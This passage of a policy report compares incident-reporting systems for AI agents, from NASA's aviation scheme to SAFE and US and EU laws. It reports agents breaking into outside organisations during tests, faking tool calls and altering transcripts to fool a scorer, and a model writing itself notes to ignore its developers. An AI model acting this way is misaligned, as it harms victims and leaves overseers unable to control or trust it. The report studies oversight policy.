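| Industry sharing centres | Reports from member companies | Anonymity towards other members, and some legal protection for sharing attack data |

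NASA's reporting system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

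A pilot sends NASA a form, and analysts may call back with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the pilot's name, stamped as proof of the report, and keeps no copy of that part. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it can record the violation but will usually waive the penalty, as long as the pilot reported within ten days and the violation was unintentional. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. *Flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from the AI agent company TinyFish, says that nobody has ever breached a reporter's anonymity.

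The waiver would do less for an AI company, which fears lawsuits and lost customers more than the loss of a licence. Removing names also works poorly in an industry with few companies, because everyone would guess which one had written an anonymous report about 700 agents breaking into Hugging Face. Removing names would work much better for 10,000 private owners.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents with technical help from manufacturers and airlines, as METR and Redwood relied on OpenAI, but the board controls the inquiry and writes the report. When Boeing shared details of an unfinished investigation with journalists in June 2024, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the investigation's information. At OpenAI, by contrast, the investigators could lose access.

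The Cyber Safety Review Board tried to bring this approach to computer security. It had members from government and industry but couldn't compel anyone to testify. In its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, the board still called the intrusion preventable and criticised the company's security culture. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members while they were examining Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. A board that exists only by executive decision can be shut down mid-investigation, whereas the NTSB gets its powers from Congress.

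Industry sharing centres date from a 1998 presidential directive that encouraged banks, power companies and others to pool warnings about attacks. A bank reports a suspicious network address, the centre removes the bank's name, and other members can block the address the same day. Such a report is easier to share than an agent's trace because, like a malware sample, it reveals little about the bank's own mistakes.

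European aviation law requires people to report and protects those who do. Pustozerova and colleagues cite its principle of "just culture", under which an airline employee isn't punished for an honest mistake, and its rule that names must be removed from the reports.

### The SAFE draft

On 4 August 2026 an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance published draft guidelines for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The alliance was a week old and had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, the victim of the July intrusion, led the drafting.

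Under the proposal described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorized. They would also have to report certain near misses and preserve the prompts, traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials involved. The 72-hour deadline in the table below comes from Cybersecurity Dive.

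| Deadline | What a SAFE member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisation |
| 72 hours | Tell customers whose data was credibly exposed |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on what it has fixed |

Reporting in the Medicare case was much slower than these deadlines would allow. If they had run from 12 August, by which time OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in, SAFE would have received a report by 18 August and the public might have read one by 11 September. OpenAI first emailed the Australian agency on 10 September.

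Under the draft, a member would have to report an incident regardless of its agent's intent, even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic's agents had been told they were in a simulation before they broke into real systems. The rule is sensible because the victim's losses are the same either way and nobody can establish within four days what an agent believed.

Near misses are harder to define. The failed attempts to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare might count. Some harmful behaviour seems to fall outside the list. For example, an agent that deletes its own owner's database hasn't entered anyone else's system or exposed a secret, and the agents on DseWiki edited pages that anybody was allowed to edit.

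The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names NASA's reporting system as a model, and an Nvidia vice president told Axios that the harness, the software that runs an agent, would be its flight recorder. But NASA's system relies on what pilots choose to write, while accident boards such as the NTSB use flight recorders. SAFE would ask for the detailed evidence of an accident inquiry without the NTSB's subpoenas or its protection in court, and it has no equivalent of the FAA's waiver.

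The draft's main weakness is that it has no safe harbour. TinyFish notes that regulators and affected parties would keep all their legal rights, so a victim's lawyer could demand the evidence a member had preserved. This is less of a change than it sounds, because American courts can already penalise a company for destroying evidence when it expects a lawsuit. The new risk comes from the reports, in which a member would explain within days what it thinks went wrong. Lawyers will probably want those reports to contain very little.

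Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But companies that join an alliance for sharing are the most likely to favor sharing. According to Cybersecurity Dive, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, whose agents had caused the best-known incidents, was a member in August.

SAFE is still a proposal. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists it as a request for comments, and there is no public sign that anyone has adopted it or filed a report. The draft calls for neutral, independent governance, but nobody has yet named an organisation to hold the evidence.

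### Sharing among the largest developers

OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Frontier Model Forum, along with Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes three kinds of information members exchange: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as the methods of a known attacker, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including model autonomy. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, such as testing models or improving safeguards, so a company can warn its competitors about a flaw without helping them build a better product.

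The Forum distinguishes sharing, which is continuous and runs in all directions, from reporting, which means notifying an authority after a defined event. The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so might trigger a duty to report, and it considers voluntary channels better for near misses. This view has some merit, since a developer's early suspicions are often wrong. But voluntary channels also suit the Forum's members, because the public and the victims learn nothing from a private exchange.

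The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies but gives no examples or figures, so outsiders can't judge how much members share. The agreement was 16 months old in July 2026, when OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It is unclear whether any member had passed on a private warning before then. The examples in the Forum's first category all involve attackers, and an agent that deletes a folder by accident wouldn't fit easily into any of the three categories.

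### Reports from small owners

A private owner can't join the Forum. If an owner told one of the three developers about the deletions, that developer could share the information with the other members, but the owner might never hear what they found.

SAFE is open to anyone who deploys AI, which could include a person with one agent on a home computer, but its procedure is written for a company with a security team and lawyers. If every owner in the hypothetical case followed it, the four harmful runs a day would lead to about 1,460 first reports a year, each with a published account and a progress update. It would make far more sense for the volunteers who maintain the program to file one report and keep it current, while owners send them short notes and traces.

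Medicine's adverse event reports are a better model for those notes. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for adopting such reports for AI, because many risks appear only after deployment. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the drug thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, accepts reports of suspected side effects from patients as well as doctors, without requiring proof that a drug caused them.

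Drug regulators can also find patterns in such reports without knowing how many people took each drug. They compare the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the share for all other drugs. Suppose a reporting office has 100 reports about the hypothetical agent program, 30 of which mention deleted files, and 1,000 reports about other agents, 50 of which do:

Reporting ratio = (30 / 100) / (50 / 1,000) = 6

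Regulators commonly look closer when the ratio is at least 2, there are three or more cases, and a statistical test rules out chance. The office could use the ratio to decide which traces to request first, without knowing the number of runs. But the ratio doesn't show that the agent is six times as dangerous, since one news story about deletions could prompt many similar reports.

An owner whose agent has deleted an accounting firm's folder has good reasons to stay silent, because the firm may want compensation. Anonymity would protect the owner at the firm's expense. NASA's aviation safety reporting system avoids this conflict by leaving accidents to other agencies, and an office that collects reports about AI agents could do the same by promising anonymity only for near misses.

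Owners who require approval before each deletion could supply many of these. If 2,000 of the 10,000 owners did so, their agents would ask to delete the wrong folder about 24 times a month. Each time an owner read the request and refused, no files would be lost, nobody could sue, and the trace would still be on the screen. As soon as the owner clicked "no", the program could offer to send the trace with names and tokens removed.

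## Legal duties to report incidents

An owner who ignores the program's offer to send a trace does not break any law. Duties to report AI incidents are new and fall mostly on large companies. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union required such reports for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws.

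### Six duties compared

A law that requires incident reports has to specify who must report, which events trigger the duty, who receives the report, how soon it is due and what the recipient may share. A short deadline does little if the triggering events hardly ever occur, or if the recipient can't pass the report to anyone who could act on it.

The American entries in the table come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. Articles 55 and 73 are in the EU's AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of products that contain software, such as routers and apps.

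| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | With whom the recipient may share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | Other government bodies, at its discretion |
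| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | Same as California |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Other authorities, under confidentiality rules |
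| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | National market regulator | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Other authorities, under confidentiality rules |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | National response team and ENISA | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details | Response teams in EU countries where the product is on sale |

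The state laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk at a tenth of that amount. High-risk systems are those with sensitive uses, such as hiring staff or running a power grid. All three states also require a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts lives at imminent risk.

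SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois law takes effect the same day. Its independent audits start a year later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

In Europe, Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, when Article 73 also took effect. However, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain, the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect until then. The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report since 11 September 2026, while most of their other duties under it begin in December 2027.

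### The American threshold

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same words. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. This means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage to property.
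- A loss of control over a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

As far as anyone knows, the break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so only the rule about deception could cover them. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies that rule to the Hugging Face intrusion and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may only have used every available means to finish a task. The condition that the test not be designed to provoke the behavior was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company.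 The condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths.

Arnold and Llerena were writing in July, before outside investigators had read the agents' transcripts. The investigators found that agents had faked tool calls and altered about 7% of the transcripts, which makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. OpenAI's lawyers could still reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than the company's controls or monitoring. The findings are much weaker evidence of a higher risk of catastrophe.

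Other incidents of 2026 fit the definition even less well. The model in the Medicare case showed no public sign of having deceived OpenAI. Claude broke into real companies in Anthropic's tests after reading instructions that described a simulation. The unreleased OpenAI model that wrote itself notes to ignore messages from developers fits better, but a prosecutor would again have to connect those notes to a possible catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout has clearly met the states' definition. They add that the main American hacking law requires proof that somebody intended the unauthorised access, so a company whose agent acts by itself will usually escape that law too.

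The hypothetical agent falls far short of the $1 billion threshold. Its 1,460 deletions a year would have to cost about $685,000 each to reach that total. Even then they wouldn't meet the threshold, because the damage has to come from a single incident.

Even when an incident qualifies, the report could be very short. In all three states, the reporting form covers only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident was connected with internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what a government would want to know about an escape, such as how hard the test environment was to leave, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took and whether anything similar had happened before.

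Every frontier developer has to report incidents, whatever its revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms for New York. But all three states limit fines for failing to report to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

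Arnold and Llerena would make the trigger much broader by requiring reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or show a failure of safety or security, even if nobody has been hurt. Their main argument is convincing. Often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen, until after an investigation. A law that makes reporting depend on the answers would therefore have developers decide these questions before they have the evidence. Because the states ask for so little in a report, a developer could file many of them with little effort.

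### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion was a "serious incident"

The EU's definition also depends on harm. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

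The intrusion at Hugging Face killed nobody and didn't disrupt a power grid, so calling it a serious incident under the Act's own wording would require arguing that breaking into a company's servers seriously harms its property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but as Fischer and Presta point out, the guidance isn't binding. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed also covers serious breaches, but it is voluntary.

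OpenAI eventually reported the intrusion to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises large models, which avoided a dispute about whether it had to. But according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office found the documents insufficient. It then sent formal requests for information. On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She didn't name the companies, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them the same day.

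Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU.

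The Commission may not need to prove that there was a serious incident, because providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could count as a failure to do so. The companies' best defence is probably the AI Act's research exemption, which covers testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI and Anthropic meant their tests to stay inside an isolated environment, which supports the exemption. But the agents attacked real organisations, and the limit on real-world testing is meant to prevent that kind of harm. Lawyers disagree about which argument is stronger, and no court has ruled.

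The maximum fines are far larger than in the United States. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual sales. For a company with sales of $10 billion, that is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Who owes nothing

These laws assume that a large company trained the model or sells the system, and that the company will know when something goes wrong. In the hypothetical case, most of the people involved have no duty to report anything.

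| Party | Likely duty to report the deletions |
|---|---|
| The three developers | None, unless a deletion counts as a critical or serious incident |
| Small maker of an open-weight model | None, if it has never trained a frontier model |
| Volunteers who maintain the program | None, while the project isn't commercial |
| Host | Generally none for what a customer's agent does to outsiders |
| Owner who runs the agent at home | None |
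| Company that runs the agent | Only if the system is high-risk, in which case it must tell the provider and the authorities |
| Accounting firm | In the EU, possibly a duty to report the loss of its clients' personal data within 72 hours |

The victim could therefore be the only party with a legal duty to report the incident. Under European data protection law, the accidental destruction of personal data is a breach, and the organisation responsible for the data must report any breach that could harm people. The accounting firm would have three days to explain what had happened to its clients' tax files, while the owner, who has the trace, could legally stay silent.

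The Cyber Resilience Act is the closest to how the response teams that security engineers already know work, because reports go to a national team that can warn other national teams. Manufacturers must also tell affected users, which none of the state laws requires. Organisations that support open-source programs with commercial uses may have lighter reporting duties, and the foundation behind OpenClaw might be such an organisation. A vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" only if a malicious actor has used it. A hidden instruction that makes the agent delete files could therefore qualify, but an accidental deletion would not, because there is no attacker. An accidental deletion might count as a severe security incident if it damaged the product's ability to protect data, although an agent can delete a stranger's folder while the product itself keeps working normally.

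Harm that several agents cause together is another difficulty. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidelines for Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one event. Its example is German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose although no company had arranged it. The same assumption would hide the hypothetical deletions, which are minor individually and serious only as a pattern.

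The draft also gives outsiders such as users and academics no structured way to report. All three American states give members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents, but officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. The accounting firm would also have to explain in its report why losing the folder was a critical safety incident.

### Reporting beyond the largest models

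Matias and Zhang, who work with Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, wrote their October memo in response to New York's law. They consider the law an important step but argue that a threshold based on computing power can't account for agents. A small model with access to a company's bank account may do more damage than a larger one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and where people deploy it.

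The hypothetical program would clearly meet those criteria, because it runs unattended and can delete files. Deciding who should have to report is harder. The memo's proposal to cover the whole chain of deployment would include the owners, but a duty on all 10,000 of them would be nearly impossible to enforce because nobody has a list. It would be more realistic to require reports from companies that host agents or sell access to them, and to make reporting very easy for everyone else.

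Matias and Zhang also call for independent incident reporting, with strong standards for documenting and limiting conflicts of interest. They argue that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. The 72-hour deadline could have this effect because the clock starts only when a developer has learned enough to believe that an incident occurred. A developer that never searches its old records can therefore put off reporting indefinitely, while one that searches them, as Anthropic did in July, may have to report what it finds. Outsiders who collect reports from victims, hosts and owners don't have this reason to avoid looking for incidents.

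Independence would not solve every problem. The memo warns that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. There are also no agreed standards for what an incident report or a later analysis should contain. Matias and Zhang therefore want shared infrastructure that makes reporting easier. A volunteer could then file a useful report about the hypothetical agent in a few minutes, and an independent office could group it with other reports before anyone knew whether a legal threshold applied.

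### Mandatory and voluntary reports

A legal duty to report incidents mainly helps with companies that would otherwise keep quiet. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, the companies that share the most also attract the most scrutiny. OpenAI disclosed findings from over a thousand transcripts, which its critics could then discuss, while a developer that disclosed nothing avoided such criticism.

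Computer security offers some evidence that duties to report incidents reduce harm. American states passed laws at different times requiring organizations to tell people when their data was stolen. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared the states in a 2011 study and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. That effect is modest, and reports that stay inside a government office might achieve less than telling the people affected.

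Reporting duties also encourage companies to write down as little as they can. In October 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined four companies for playing down break-ins in their public filings. One of them, Unisys, had described the risk as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people who respond to breaches and found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a full report, so that nobody can demand it in court. An AI company's lawyers would have the same reason to prevent a detailed account of why a model misbehaved.

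A broad duty can instead produce too many unnecessary reports. In September 2018, a few months after European data protection law began to require breach reports, Britain's regulator said that it was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line and that about a third concerned breaches that didn't need reporting. AI agencies with few expert staff could easily spend their time screening out such cases.

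Voluntary schemes can collect reports that legal duties are unlikely to cover, especially reports of near misses, but participants can leave at any time. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that the number of attack warnings shared through one government system fell by about 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. The SAFE draft and the Frontier Model Forum also depend on voluntary participation, and have far fewer potential contributors.

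The two approaches can be combined. A 2022 American law on critical infrastructure requires companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but bars courts from using the reports as evidence. Victims can still sue and obtain the underlying records. The government missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule that would put the duty into effect, so it is too early to say whether the protection makes reports franker. The three state AI laws exempt reports from public records requests but don't protect them in court. The Commission doesn't protect reports in court either, although according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

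Aviation's distinction between accidents and near misses would probably suit AI agents too, with a legal duty to report harm to outsiders and some protection for the reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a fuller report later, which would also give engineers time to contain the problem before legal review of the full report begins.

### Reports that stop at a border

If the Medicare break-in had been a critical safety incident and the deadline had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed the Australian agency. The office could have passed the report to the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but its list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments or victims. Officials in California might therefore have known about a security flaw in an Australian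 government system before the people who could fix it.

The laws also differ in geographical scope. New York's covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's has no explicit geographical limit. A single serious event could require separate reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, each with its own deadline and form. Each state would accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead, but Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. Europe has a better mechanism for sharing confidential information, because Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange it with regulators in countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision.

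Some governments and companies have promised to do more by sharing alerts about serious incidents, which is what the Australian agency needed in August. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made this promise on 9 November 2026 when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

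The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Google and Meta had joined a voluntary White House accord on controls and audits in September. An alert might therefore not reach two of the largest developers or the two countries where most of the leading models come from. The Paris Call also sets no deadlines, so a signatory could wait 83 days after a break-in to tell the victim, as OpenAI did with Medicare, without breaking its promise.
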